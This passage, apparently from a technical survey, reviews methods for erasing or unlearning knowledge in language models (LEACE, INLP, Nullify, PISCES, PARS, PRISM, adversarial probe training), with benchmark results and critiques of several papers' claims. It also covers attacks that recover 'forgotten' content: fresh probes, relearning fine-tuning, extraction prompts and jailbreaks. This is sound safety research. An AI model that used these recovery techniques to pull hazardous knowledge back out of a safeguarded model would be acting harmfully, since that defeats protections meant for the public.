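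Suppose the first coordinate of a hidden state measures hazardous content and the second measures academic style. The examples closest to the boundary between the classes are (1, 0.5), which is hazardous, and (−1, −0.5), which is harmless. A probe that uses only the first coordinate and a probe pointing along (1, 0.5) both classify these examples correctly, but each example is a distance of 1 from the first probe's decision boundary and about 1.12 from the second's. Standard training on separable data moves towards the widest margin, so it finds the second probe. INLP would then remove the direction (1, 0.5) and leave only x₂ − 0.5x₁, which mixes style with hazardous content.

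Kumar and colleagues tested the consequences on four text-classification tasks. One was MultiNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence contradicts another. Words like "never" and "nothing" correlate with contradiction in that dataset. Two tasks used tweets, with the writer's gender or race as the concept, and the fourth used synthetic text. For each task, they trained a classifier on examples that all had the same value of the concept, so it could not learn to use the concept. A method that removes only the concept should leave such a classifier unchanged.

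INLP reduced task accuracy to chance on MultiNLI at every level of correlation between the task and the concept except zero, and to below 60% on the two tweet tasks. On the synthetic task, with the task and concept labels agreeing on 80% of examples, the classifier still relied on the concept when INLP was stopped as task accuracy began to drop. Changing the concept in the input moved the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 points, more than before INLP.

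In experiments with adversarial removal, which trains the model against a probe, the probe's accuracy stopped falling at about the level of agreement between the two labels, because harmless features alone predict the concept that well. A representation that still contains the concept can give the same probe accuracy as one that doesn't. An auditor who finds that a probe still beats guessing therefore has to work out how much of its accuracy comes from correlated features.

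The proof doesn't cover LEACE, because LEACE trains no probe. But it removes all covariance between the label and the hidden state, whether that comes from hazardous content or from academic style, so the choice of comparison texts matters just as much.

This problem arises in practice with the standard WMDP data. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) reports that most unlearning methods, except RMU, had trouble with the original forget and retain texts, especially in biology. It hypothesizes that the two collections differ in many incidental ways, so a method can meet its training objective by exploiting one of those differences. The paper's remedy was to use a language model to turn both collections into question-and-answer pairs, so that they shared a format. Castaing reaches a similar conclusion and suggests using only biology prompts as the harmless class. An eraser fitted on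 virology papers against harmless biology papers should remove something closer to the hazardous knowledge than one fitted against general web text.

### Leakage within a subject

Even well-chosen comparison texts leave a problem, because hazardous text is part of biology. Suppose that a quarter of the fitting texts are hazardous biology, a quarter are harmless biology and half are about other subjects. The developer wants to erase "hazardous" but keep "biology" readable, so after the erasure, biology texts should average 1 along some direction and the rest should average 0. Linear guardedness requires the hazardous texts to have the same average as the non-hazardous texts. The only averages that meet both conditions are 0.5 for hazardous biology and 1.5 for harmless biology.

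The eraser's guarantee holds over the whole collection, but a probe trained only on biology texts can now identify the hazardous ones better than chance, using the direction that marks biology.

He and colleagues call this conditional leakage and prove that it follows whenever the two labels are associated and the useful one stays linearly readable. The covariance between the hidden state and the erased label has two parts, one from differences within each group and one from the difference between groups. LEACE makes the two parts sum to zero, so if the between-group part isn't zero, the within-group part can't be either.

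They measured the effect on 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital, using embeddings (the vectors an image model computes) rather than a language model's hidden states. The useful label was a collapsed lung, and the label to erase was a chest tube, a sign of invasive treatment. Of the 1,423 images with a tube, 1,253 also showed a collapsed lung. They scored probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random image with a tube above a random image without one, so guessing scores 0.5.

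After LEACE, an attacker with both the erased embeddings and the diagnosis could still detect tubes among patients with the same diagnosis, scoring 0.771, compared with 0.870 before erasure. Most of this came from nonlinear probes, since a linear one scored 0.606. Two common audits did not detect the problem. A linear probe trained and scored on the fitting data got exactly 0.5, as the mathematics guarantees, and an attacker who saw only the erased embeddings scored 0.804, less than the 0.886 achievable from the diagnosis alone. LEACE also damaged the useful signal, lowering a linear probe's score for collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731.

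A proposed variant, TC-LEACE, applies LEACE within each group instead. It removes up to two directions for a two-valued useful label and needs no labels at run time. It brought the collapsed-lung probe back up to 0.865, with about the same leakage within groups (0.767). The erased label remains predictable from the useful one, but this matters little for unlearning, where a probe may still predict that a biology text is likelier than a poem to be hazardous. The best use of LEACE for a hazardous subject is therefore probably to erase the difference between hazardous and harmless biology within biology alone.

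### New data

LEACE estimates the class means from a finite sample, so they do not match exactly on new data. He et al. show that when the label is easy to read, the remaining squared gap between the means, measured in whitened coordinates, grows in proportion to d/n, where d is the number of coordinates and n is the number of fitting examples.

The gap is small when there are plenty of examples. LEACE was also run on 85 pairs of celebrity face attributes, fitted on roughly 90,000 images with 768 coordinates each. On new images, linear probes scored between 0.538 and 0.554, and small neural networks scored between 0.863 and 0.903.

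An eraser fitted on few examples leaves much of the label decodable. In *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, Razdan and Balamurugan (2026) prompted three language models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters to show one of seven traits, such as sycophancy or humour, or its opposite, and averaged the hidden states over each response. They fitted each eraser on 120 of these averages, trained a fresh probe on 40 more and tested it on another 40. The probe's accuracy fell from 89.3% to 66.3% after LEACE removed one direction, and to 66.9% after INLP removed 20. Removing randomly chosen directions had almost no effect.

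An accuracy of 66% is well above the 50% that guessing would give. The small sample is a likely reason, since these models' vectors have thousands of coordinates, more than 10 for each example. The experiment didn't test the erasure of knowledge, because the labels were traits that the prompt had asked for, and Razdan and Balamurugan generated no text after the erasure. But it suggests that a developer with a few hundred examples of a hazardous subject shouldn't expect a probe to fail on new examples after erasure.

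### Where to put the eraser

Castaing found that a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to which layer to steer. In a quick test on 38 prompts in Gemma-2-2B, probes scored 68% at the first layer, about 87% through most of the middle layers and between 97% and 100% at most layers from 19 onwards. Yet steering removed more knowledge at layer 16 than at layer 25. One possible reason is that the subject is easiest to decode at late layers, after the model has already done most of the computation for its answer. Castaing also found that the useful layers varied from model to model with no consistent pattern.

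Erasing at one layer changes the hidden states at every later layer, so later erasers may fail if they are fitted on the original model. *LEACE* therefore fits the erasers one layer at a time, in order, using hidden states that the earlier erasers have already edited.

The choice of token also matters. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) trained probes to identify the current and preceding tokens from a hidden state in Llama models. At the last token of a name such as "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy dropped sharply, probably because the model replaces information about the separate words with information about what the name refers to. The last token of "the Lisbon earthquake" is therefore a sensible place to erase what the model has retrieved about the event, but the last token of the question is a better place to erase the answer the model is about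 to give. An eraser fitted at one of these positions is not guaranteed to work at the other.

The developer also has to choose between running the eraser as an extra step and building it into the weights. The extra step, often called a hook, changes the hidden states each time the model runs, and anyone who holds the weights can delete it. If the eraser is an orthogonal projection, the developer can make an equivalent change to the weights by applying the projection to the output of every matrix that writes to the residual stream, so that no component writes along the removed direction.

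This equivalence holds only when the same direction is removed at every layer. Castaing found that removing one layer's direction throughout the model did unnecessary damage, because the direction for a subject changes from layer to layer. A separate LEACE eraser for each layer of the residual stream is harder to fold into the weights, since the stream also carries the output of earlier layers.

### Projections built for unlearning

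Some newer methods use projections on hidden states but choose the directions without a probe or a label for each example. Wu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection*, place a projection of the form x − QᵀQx after the feed-forward part (the MLP) of a few layers. The rows of Q are the directions to remove. The method finds them in two stages:

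1. Collect hidden states for 200 forget examples and 200 retain examples. Remove from the forget states everything that lies in the span of the retain states, and start Q with the main directions of variation in what is left.
2. Adjust Q by gradient descent to raise the model's loss on the forget data and lower it on the retain data, while the model's own weights stay fixed.

On Llama-2 7B, Wu and colleagues removed four school science subjects one after another and used language and social studies as the retain set. They scored each method by its accuracy on the retained subjects minus its accuracy on the forgotten ones. Both accuracies were scaled so that 0 means guessing and 1 means the original model's accuracy, so a perfect score is 1. After all four removals, the method scored 0.905, and its accuracy on the forgotten subjects was 30%, about what guessing gives. The best rival scored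 0.785 and RMU scored 0.104.

Two directions per subject were enough, since one gave a score of only 0.591 and three or four did no better than two. The number of layers mattered less. Scores for one to four layers ranged from 0.855 to 0.905, a difference no larger than the variation between runs.

On WMDP, the method had a larger advantage when Wu and colleagues removed biology, chemistry and cybersecurity one after another than when they removed all three at once. It scored 0.891 in the sequential test, against 0.810 for the best competing method. In the simultaneous test, it scored 0.902, against 0.895 for a standard fine-tuning method and 0.872 for RMU. The method's main benefit is that later removals don't undo earlier ones.

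The WMDP test is also an easy test of precision because the retain set again covered language and social studies, so a projection that erased all of biology would lose nothing on it. Wu and colleagues measured which answer letters the model chose but did not train probes on the projected hidden states. Their results therefore support the claim about the model's outputs but do not show whether the knowledge is undecodable.

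*Nullify* (Zhai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does more to protect retained knowledge. It computes a correction from the hidden state h at the last token of the user's prompt and adds it to every prompt token in ten of Llama-2 7B's 32 layers. The correction is αMh, where α sets the strength and M is a fixed matrix for each layer. M first applies a projection that sends the hidden states of retain prompts almost to zero, so those prompts receive almost no correction. It then applies a regression that maps what remains of the forget prompts' hidden states onto a target vector. This vector is the average difference between hidden states when the memorized answer follows the question and when "I don't know" follows it. Setting α to −2 pushes the model away from answering forget prompts and towards abstaining.

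On TOFU, with 10% of the data in the forget set, *Nullify* kept the model's general usefulness at 0.62, the same as a model retrained without the forget set. Its forget quality, which measures from 0 to 1 how closely its answers match the retrained model's, was 0.58, compared with 0.47 for the best competing method. On the news articles in MUSE, recall of the forget set fell from 0.63 to 0.27, compared with 0.33 for the retrained model, while recall of the retain set fell only from 0.54 to 0.51.

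Zhai and colleagues also tried about 11,200 prompts designed to extract the forgotten answers. Averaged over six kinds of attack, the exact answer appeared in 9.5% of *Nullify*'s outputs, the same rate as the retrained model and down from 39.1%. The two models differed on some attacks, though. When simply asked the questions, *Nullify* gave the answer 25.3% of the time and the retrained model 8.5%.

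Because of its design, *Nullify* is unlikely to make anything undecodable. Every forget prompt has the same target r, so the matrix M can only push hidden states along r, by an amount v·h for some fixed vector v. At the first edited layer, the last token's hidden state becomes h − 2(v·h)r. Unless 2(v·r) is exactly 1, a linear map can undo this edit, so a fresh linear probe can read everything it could read before. Razdan and Balamurugan prove in general that an invertible linear edit preserves whatever an unrestricted linear probe can read. In their experiments, fresh probes scored 89.3% both before and after an edit of this type.

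Protecting the retain set also limits how much a method can forget. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) derives this limit for weight edits. If an edit may act only on directions that the retain data barely use, and the forget data lie entirely outside those directions, the edit cannot change the forget data's representations. Hazardous and harmless biology probably share most of their directions. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) calls it an open question whether enough room for edits remains once the retain set covers the harmless side of the same subject. So the closely matched texts that help an eraser find the right direction may leave these methods few directions to edit.

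### Editing the weights instead

Weight edits with the same protection can do well on WMDP. *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026) reduced accuracy on the biology questions from 63.6% to 27.3%, while accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, fell only from 57.7% to 56.5%. The comparison with other methods is less convincing, because they were probably badly tuned for this setup. RMU scored 23% on MMLU in the same experiment, which is worse than guessing, although the original WMDP experiments found that methods of this kind did little damage to general knowledge.

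Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, instead edit individual vectors in the weights, using a method called PISCES. The output of a feed-forward layer is a weighted sum of vectors, a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …, where the coefficients aᵢ depend on the input and the vectors vᵢ are fixed after training. One vector often mixes several concepts, so PISCES separates them with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to express each vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. It selects the features that promote words related to the target, such as names from Harry Potter, and a person checks the selection. It then finds the vectors vᵢ that contain these features strongly, sets the features to negative values and writes the altered vectors back into the model.

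Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested the method on eleven concepts, using 50 open questions about each and further questions on similar subjects. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of the original model's.

| Model | Method | Erased concept | Similar subjects | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | RMU | 21.8% | 77.2% | 92.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | PISCES | 14.3% | 84.1% | 97.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RMU | 8.3% | 86.7% | 99.3% |
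| Llama-3.1-8B | PISCES | 7.7% | 87.6% | 99.4% |

PISCES did better than RMU on the smaller model, but on the larger one the differences were within the margin of error. This evaluation is a better test of knowledge than multiple choice because its questions are open-ended, and a better test of precision than Wu and colleagues' retain set because it includes questions on similar subjects.

PISCES can remove only what the autoencoder has captured. In Gemma it worked best on concepts with clear features, such as golf and baseball, and worse on uranium, for which the autoencoder had no closely matching feature. It also doesn't edit the attention layers, which may store some knowledge, or the vectors that represent the input tokens. A later method, *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026), edits those vectors.

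## Training a model against probes

A linear eraser edits a finished model, and its guarantee covers only linear probes. The other main way to make knowledge undecodable is minimax training, which retrains the model. It alternates between training a probe to decode the forget set from the hidden states and training the model's weights so that the probe fails. The probe can be nonlinear, or it can generate whole answers instead of choosing a label. The edit is also stored in the weights, so it can't be removed the way a hook can. However, no theorem like the one behind LEACE establishes when the training has succeeded.

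### The minimax objective

Let θ be the model's weights and φ the probe's weights. Training looks for

min over θ of [ L_forget(θ) + α · L_retain(θ) − β · min over φ of L_probe(θ, φ) ]

L_forget is low when the model does not give the forget-set answers, and L_retain is low when it performs well on the retain set. L_probe is low when the probe decodes the forgotten content from the hidden states. The inner minimum is the loss of the best possible probe, and the minus sign means that training pushes the model to raise that loss. The constants α and β weight the retain and probe terms.

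Finding the best probe takes a full training run, which is too slow to repeat after every change to the model. In practice, developers alternate between short steps:

1. Freeze the model and update the probe a few times to lower L_probe.
2. Freeze the probe and update the model to lower L_forget and L_retain and to raise L_probe.
3. Repeat until the losses settle.

Step 2 treats the probe as fixed, even though the best probe changes whenever the model does. *Deep Concept Removal* (Klochkov, Ton and colleagues, 2023) shows why this is legitimate. A change in θ affects the best probe's loss directly, through the hidden states, and indirectly, through the shift in φ. At the best probe, the slope of the loss with respect to φ is zero, so the indirect effect vanishes. This only works if the probe is the best one for the current model, and if it lags behind, the model trains against an out-of-date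 probe.

### Gradient reversal

Many implementations merge the two updates into one by using a gradient reversal layer, which Yaroslav Ganin and Victor Lempitsky introduced in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) to make an image classifier's features look the same for two different sources of data. The layer sits between the hidden state and the probe and has no trainable weights. On the forward pass, it passes the hidden state to the probe unchanged. On the backward pass, which computes how each weight should change, it multiplies the signal by −λ. The probe's weights come after the layer, so they move to lower the probe's loss, while the model's weights come before it and move to raise that loss. The constant λ sets how strongly the model is trained to raise the probe's loss.

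*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) describes the gradient reversal layer as a "pseudo-function" R with R(x) = x and a derivative of −1. No function can satisfy both conditions. Training aims for a saddle point, where neither the probe nor the model can improve its own objective by making a small change to its own parameters.

*Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-based Preference Optimization* (Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) applies gradient reversal to language models. Its method, REPO, uses prompts, each with a toxic and a harmless continuation. A small two-layer network takes the final layer's hidden state at every token and predicts whether the token came from the toxic or the harmless continuation. Reading each token separately matters because a probe that averaged over the whole text could miss information at a few positions. A retain term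 compares the model's next-token probabilities on harmless text with those of a frozen copy of the original model.

REPO has no separate forget loss. A language model computes its token scores as a linear function of the final hidden state, so if the hidden states of toxic text match those of harmless text, the next-token probabilities match too. On GPT-2 small, the average toxicity score for the training prompts was 0.096 after REPO, 0.153 after RMU and 0.139 after NPO (negative preference optimization), a fine-tuning method that makes forget-set text less likely than it was under the original model. However, REPO's label has only two values, toxic and harmless. Hiding that label suits removing a style of writing, but as with the "hazardous biology" label in the previous section, it would not remove the separate facts within a subject.

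### A probe that is too slow or too good

To see what can go wrong, suppose a model has one informative coordinate, which equals s for events before 1800 and −s for later ones. The probe multiplies this coordinate by a weight w and converts the result into a probability that the event came before 1800. If s is not zero, a probe can separate the two groups perfectly, so the model has erased the distinction only when s = 0.

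Training starts at s = 1 and w = 0. The probe's updates raise w so that it can read the label, and the model's updates lower s to prevent this. By the time s reaches 0, w is about 1, so making s negative raises the probe's loss further. The probe is then wrong about every event, and its updates lower w until it is negative, after which the model's updates push s back up. With very small steps, s² + w² stays constant, so the pair circles forever and the century is unreadable only at the instants when s passes through 0. With larger simultaneous steps, as in gradient reversal, the circle widens. A real model has a retain loss and other forces that may damp this motion, but they are not guaranteed to.

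The obvious remedy is to train the probe to convergence before each model update, but then the model's gradient can vanish. With s = 1, a converged probe has a very large w and predicts every label with near certainty, so its loss is nearly flat. The slope that pushes the model to reduce s falls from about 0.27 at w = 1 to about 0.0005 at w = 10. The model therefore receives almost no signal when the label is easiest to read. The survey *Small Data Challenges in Big Data Era* (2019) notes that gradient reversal is vulnerable to these vanishing gradients because it optimizes the true minimax objective.

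Training against probes is difficult in practice as well as in theory. *BLIND* (2022), which proposes a way to remove bias from text classifiers, reports that adversarial training was "highly unstable and impractical" in its setting.

Klochkov and colleagues use a different penalty, which trains the model to shrink the best probe's weights instead of raising the probe's loss. They fit the probe with a penalty on large weights, so its best weights are exactly zero when the hidden states contain no linearly readable information about the label. Scaling up the hidden states would also shrink the probe's weights, without removing any information, so they normalize the hidden states first. They call their choice of training penalty "purely heuristic".

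They also found that the location of the probes matters. They trained image classifiers on handwritten digits with a striped background that revealed the correct digit, and tried to remove information about the stripes from the representation. A probe on the last hidden layer was enough for two networks, which reached up to 98% accuracy on digits without stripes. A third network, whose middle layers were much wider than its last hidden layer, reached only 84%. Adding a probe at its widest layer raised this to about 98%.

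### Maximizing a probe's loss or driving it to chance

In the toy example, the model overshoots because it is trained to maximize the loss of a particular probe. Half the events come before 1800, so a probe that always predicts 50% has a log loss of 0.69. The best probe's loss can't be higher than this, because always predicting 50% is one of the options. Maximizing the best probe's loss therefore means making it no better than chance.

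The loss of an out-of-date probe has no such ceiling. The model can raise it far above 0.69 by making the probe confidently wrong, but flipping the answers of a probe that is wrong 99% of the time makes it right 99% of the time. Probe accuracy well below 50% is therefore a warning sign, and *Deep Concept Removal* describes the ideal as a loss close to chance level. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* reports pushing a probe's detection of memorized text below chance, which the next section discusses.

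A safer design trains the model to make the probe's output match the constant guess, or stops raising the probe's loss once it reaches the baseline. Either rule still depends on an up-to-date probe. If a slow probe sits at exactly 50%, the rule stops pushing the model to remove information, even if a better probe could still read it.

### The 2018 warning

*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) documents this failure in a real system. Elazar and Goldberg trained a small recurrent network to predict the sentiment of tweets while training an adversary, connected through a gradient reversal layer, to predict the writer's race. The race labels in their source dataset had been inferred from dialect and location. They balanced the data so that guessing would be 50% accurate on both tasks.

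The adversary's accuracy dropped to about 50% and stayed there for the rest of the training. After 50 epochs it was 49.0%, which looks like complete removal. But a new classifier, the attacker, with the same architecture and trained on the same data after the network was frozen, reached 56.0%. On 166,000 tweets that had not been used in the adversarial training, it reached 59.7%.

Adversarial training did remove some information, since an attacker reached 64.5% accuracy on a network trained without an adversary. When the task was instead to predict whether a tweet mentioned another user, adversarial training lowered the attacker's accuracy only from 60.1% to 58.5% for gender and from 59.4% to 57.3% for age. The adversary's accuracy was near 50% in these cases too.

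They tried to strengthen the adversary by giving it up to 8,000 hidden units instead of 300, raising λ, restarting it from random weights every few epochs, and training it for several epochs before it began to influence the network. No single setting worked best in every case, and none removed the leak completely. On the sentiment task, raising λ to 3 increased the attacker's accuracy on race to 60.2%, and at λ = 5 the network no longer learned sentiment. Using five adversaries with different starting weights reduced the attacker's accuracy to 54.8%, but with ten the network could not learn the task.

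In a follow-up, *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues (2019) questioned part of this evidence. They tested the gender and age attackers on tweets, blogs and hotel reviews from other collections, where accuracy was mostly close to 50%. The attackers had apparently learned quirks of one sample. The same was true of attackers trained on the network without an adversary, so there may have been little general information about gender or age to remove.

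This weakens the gender and age results but not the race result, because Barrett and colleagues did not retest race. Their correction also doesn't make the adversary's score a valid measure of erasure. An auditor should still train a fresh probe, but should also test it on data from a different source.

*Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* (Song and Shmatikov, 2019) found similar leaks in other data, again with a fresh attacker of the same design as the training adversary. One network classified photographs as indoor or outdoor while an adversary tried to identify which of 365 kinds of scene each photo showed. Adversarial training cut the fresh attacker's accuracy from 31.0% to 12.6%, while guessing would give 1.4%. When Song and Shmatikov first trained a small network to translate the hidden states back towards those of an uncensored model, the attacker's accuracy rose to 19.7%. Increasing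 the adversary's weight did not help, and on two of the datasets it made the attribute easier to recover.

Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) saw the same pattern in biology. In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, they trained a network to predict the age of mice from gene expression, while an adversary tried to identify attributes of each sample, such as its source dataset. The adversary's loss rose and then levelled off, as intended. But a logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) trained afterwards still recovered considerable information about those attributes. Its accuracy mostly fell, though not steadily, as they gave the adversary more weight. They suggest two possible causes, an adversary with too little capacity and a correlation between the attributes and age. The correlation would limit any method, because a representation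 that predicts age well must then also carry some information about the attributes.

### Why a silent model may still know

A language model's decoder can also be a weaker reader than a probe. The decoder, the model's final step, multiplies the last hidden state by a matrix W to get a score for each token in the vocabulary. Suppose the last hidden state had only two coordinates and the decoder used only one of them. The other could be 1 for events before 1800 and −1 for later ones without changing any of the model's outputs, and a probe could still use it to tell perfectly whether an event came before 1800.

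*Do LLMs Really Forget?* states a general version of this as a theorem. Let S be the sensitive content of the correct answer, C the text so far, R the last hidden state and Z the next token the model outputs. A direction v of length 1 is ε-insensitive if moving R by one unit along v changes every token's score by the same amount, give or take ε. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the probabilities that softmax computes from them, so if ε = 0, moving R along v has no effect on the output.

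The theorem splits the hidden state into parts:

R = r₀ + (μ_S + ζ)v + ξ

Here r₀ is the average hidden state, μ_S is how far along v the state lies on average when the content is S, ζ is the remaining variation along v, and ξ is everything perpendicular to v. This split is always possible. The theorem then assumes that ζ and ξ are independent of both C and S, and that ζ follows a bell curve with variance τ². Under these assumptions,

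I(S; R) ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ_S)/τ²)

I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² · Var(μ_S)

The mutual information I measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. N is the entropy power of μ_S, a measure of spread that equals the variance when μ_S is normally distributed. If μ_S is normally distributed with variance 4, τ² is 1 and ε is 0.01, the hidden state contains at least 0.80 nats (about 1.2 bits) of information about S, and the output contains at most 0.0004 nats.

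The proof of the bound on R keeps only the position along v, and discarding the rest can only lose information. The position is μ_S plus independent noise, and a standard inequality gives the least entropy that such a sum can have. The proof of the bound on Z compares two possible contents, s and s′. Switching between them changes the token scores by (μ_s − μ_s′)Wv. Apart from a shared constant, no score changes by more than ε|μ_s − μ_s′|. The divergence between the two sets of output probabilities is therefore at most ε²(μ_s − μ_s′)²/2, and averaging over pairs of contents gives ε² · Var(μ_S).

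The assumptions cannot hold exactly in a real language model, because the text so far fully determines the hidden state, which makes ζ a function of C and S. It can then be independent of them only if it is constant, which would make its variance τ² zero. The bound on R is also trivial when S has finitely many possible values, such as four answer options, because the entropy power of μ_S is then zero.

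The theorem is best read as an idealized form of the two-coordinate example. It shows that information can be absent from a model's outputs but still present in its last hidden state. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* tested whether this happens in practice by training generative probes on models treated with earlier unlearning methods, and found that much of the content those methods were meant to remove was still there.

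### PARS: training against generative probes

Its remedy is Probe-Adversarial Representation Suppression (PARS), which puts generative probes into the minimax objective. At each chosen layer ℓ, a separate decoder φ^(ℓ) reads the hidden states and tries to predict each next token of the forget-set text. The probe loss at that layer is the average log loss of those predictions. With L_p as the set of chosen layers, the objective is

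min over θ of [ L_forget + α · L_retain − (β / |L_p|) · Σ over ℓ in L_p of L_probe^(ℓ)(θ, φ*) ]

where φ* stands for the probes after full optimization against the current model. The forget loss is NPO, and the retain loss is the usual next-token loss on the retain set.

The settings differ by benchmark:

| | TOFU | MUSE-News |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-3.2 1B Instruct | Llama-2 7B |
| Layers with probes | 8, 10, 12, 14 | 24, 26, 28, 30 |
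| Retain weight α | 6 | 4 |
| Probe weight β | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Extra GPU memory | 50% | 15% |

PARS also takes two hours longer to train than NPO alone on both TOFU and MUSE-News. In the paper's text, training time rises from 1 hour to 3 on TOFU and from 2 hours to 4 on MUSE-News, but a table gives the same times with the benchmarks swapped.

More importantly, the paper does not report how often the probes are updated or how close they come to φ*. In Elazar and Goldberg's experiments, these factors explained why erasure seemed to succeed against the adversary but failed against the attacker.

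The probes are also large. A decoder for Llama-2 7B has 4,096 weights for each of 32,000 tokens, about 131 million in total. PARS trains its probes on the forget set, so probes this large could memorize some of that text themselves. Because the loss covers every token, training also rewards the model for making ordinary words unpredictable, as well as the sensitive ones. Both effects could push the model to distort the hidden states of forget-set text more than removing the facts requires.

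### Results on TOFU and MUSE-News

On TOFU, the forget set covers 20 of the authors (400 questions). The table gives the percentage of answers that imply the correct one, as judged by a separate language model. The relearning column gives this percentage after 75 steps of fine-tuning on a small part of the forget set. The 64-sample column shows how much of the content appears when the model answers each question 64 times with some randomness.

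| Method | Forget set | 64 samples | Forget set after relearning | Retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.7 | 84.3 | – | 30.9 |
| NPO | 18.6 | 75.9 | 20.4 | 29.6 |
| SimNPO (a simpler NPO) | 15.6 | 76.4 | 22.4 | 32.2 |
| RMU | 17.4 | 96.7 | 26.4 | 35.4 |
| PARS | 13.0 | 73.7 | 20.4 | 34.7 |

PARS has the lowest score on the forget set, 2.6 points (about ten questions) below SimNPO, but it doesn't achieve the "perfect" forgetting claimed in the paper's summary of results. That summary also lists an 82.7% reduction in leakage over 64 samples for PARS, but the reduction in the table is 12.6%, from 84.3 to 73.7. After relearning, PARS and NPO both score 20.4. PARS rose by 7.4 points and NPO by only 1.8, so the probes did not make the forgetting more durable on this benchmark.

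PARS also had an extreme score on a test of whether a text was in the training data. The test takes the 40% of a text's tokens that are least likely under the model and averages how unlikely they are, in standard deviations. A lower score suggests that the model has not memorized the text. The original model scored −1.8, the other methods between −3.1 and −6.3, and PARS −104.6. The paper counts this as a success, but a model that had never seen the text would probably find it only mildly surprising. The score suggests that PARS damaged the model's handling of this text, and an outsider could use such an extreme score to work out what the developer tried to remove.

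On MUSE-News, the scores measure how much of the removed BBC articles the model reproduces word for word (verbatim recall) and how many questions about them it answers correctly (knowledge recall). SAM here means NPO combined with sharpness-aware minimization, which trains the model so that small changes to its weights don't undo the forgetting.

| Method | Verbatim recall | Knowledge recall | 64 samples | Verbatim after relearning | Knowledge after relearning | Knowledge, retain set |
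|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 56.3 | 63.7 | 96.4 | – | – | 55.2 |
| NPO | 0.3 | 41.3 | 90.9 | 41.5 | 50.1 | 41.8 |
| SURE | 0.0 | 38.7 | 88.7 | 39.5 | 49.5 | 40.7 |
| SAM | 0.0 | 42.3 | 83.3 | 41.3 | 50.1 | 42.6 |
| PARS | 0.9 | 40.1 | 80.6 | 26.8 | 45.3 | 41.7 |

Before relearning, PARS is about level with the other methods. After relearning, it has a clear advantage on verbatim recall, where its score of 26.8 is 35% lower than SAM's 41.3. On knowledge recall, its 45.3 is about 10% lower than SAM's 50.1. The reductions of 61% and 19% stated in the paper's text do not match its table. The smaller gains in the table are still the best evidence for PARS, because its training did not simulate the relearning attack.

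The evidence for undecodability is weaker. Every score in these tables comes from the model's own outputs, and the 64-sample column shows that the PARS model still leaks much of the content when asked repeatedly. The paper also trained probes layer by layer on MUSE-News and plotted how much knowledge they recovered from models unlearned with PARS and other methods, but its discussion of the plot doesn't include a comparison of PARS with the others. It gives the probes' answers to one question, about the year of a celebrity's party. Probes at layer 28 recovered the right year, 2005, from models unlearned with NPO, SAM and SimNPO, while the probe on the PARS model produced an unrelated phrase. Layer 28 is one of the four layers that PARS trained against, so this example doesn't show what happens at other layers.

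PARS also lowered knowledge of the retain set by about a quarter, from 55.2 to 41.7, as did the other methods. The paper did not test PARS on WMDP, so it gives no evidence about hazardous knowledge.

### PRISM: moving hidden states to a probe's safe side

Minimax training is unstable because it updates the probe and the model together. In *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning*, Yan, Liu and Jiang (2025) avoid this with PRISM, a two-stage method that trains the probe once and then freezes it.

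In the first stage, a probe learns to separate harmful text from harmless text using the original model's hidden states at one layer. For each hidden state z, the training also includes a shifted copy, z + ε · sign(g), where g is the gradient of the probe's loss with respect to z. This is approximately the shift that increases the loss most when no coordinate may move by more than ε. These copies make the probe's classification harder to change with small shifts in the hidden state.

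In the second stage, the probe stays fixed and the model changes. For each forget-set example with hidden state h, the model minimizes

−log p(harmless | h)

which moves the hidden state deep into the region that the probe classifies as harmless. This loss can't go below zero, and its slope shrinks as the probe becomes more confident, so the training settles down instead of circling. Two further parts act on the weights. One looks for the small weight change that would do most to undo the forgetting and trains the model to resist it. The other removes from each forgetting update the component that conflicts with the retain set.

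A frozen probe is the extreme case of a probe that lags behind. PRISM only has to move the forget-set states across one fixed boundary, and a fresh probe could find a different boundary that still separates them. The probe's label also has just two values, so, as with REPO, separate facts can survive. PRISM aims instead to make attacks harder, on the theory that a jailbreak (a prompt meant to bypass a model's safeguards) works by moving hidden states from the harmful region towards the harmless one. Yan and colleagues found that the median distance between the forget-set states and the probe's boundary was 24.9% larger than in the original model. This distance measures how far an attack would have to move the states, but it doesn't show how much a new probe could read.

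Experiments on the Harry Potter books in MUSE tested PRISM's parts by removing them one at a time. After 100 steps of relearning, the full method had a verbatim recall of 6.8 and a knowledge recall of 33.0. Without the probe, these were 11.1 and 41.0. Without the protection against weight changes, verbatim recall was 16.7, but knowledge recall was 32.3, about the same as with the full method. The probe therefore seems to do most to prevent the model from relearning the books' content, and the weight protection seems to do most to prevent word-for-word recall. The probe also helped before any relearning, when the score on the retain set was 49.6 with it and 36.5 without it. PRISM takes about 11 seconds per training step, compared with 6.5 for NPO.

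### Latent adversarial training: perturbations without a probe

Latent adversarial training has no probe. Its adversary adds a vector δ to the model's hidden states and chooses it to bring back the forgotten content, and the model learns to keep the content suppressed anyway:

min over θ of max over small δ of L_forget(h + δ)

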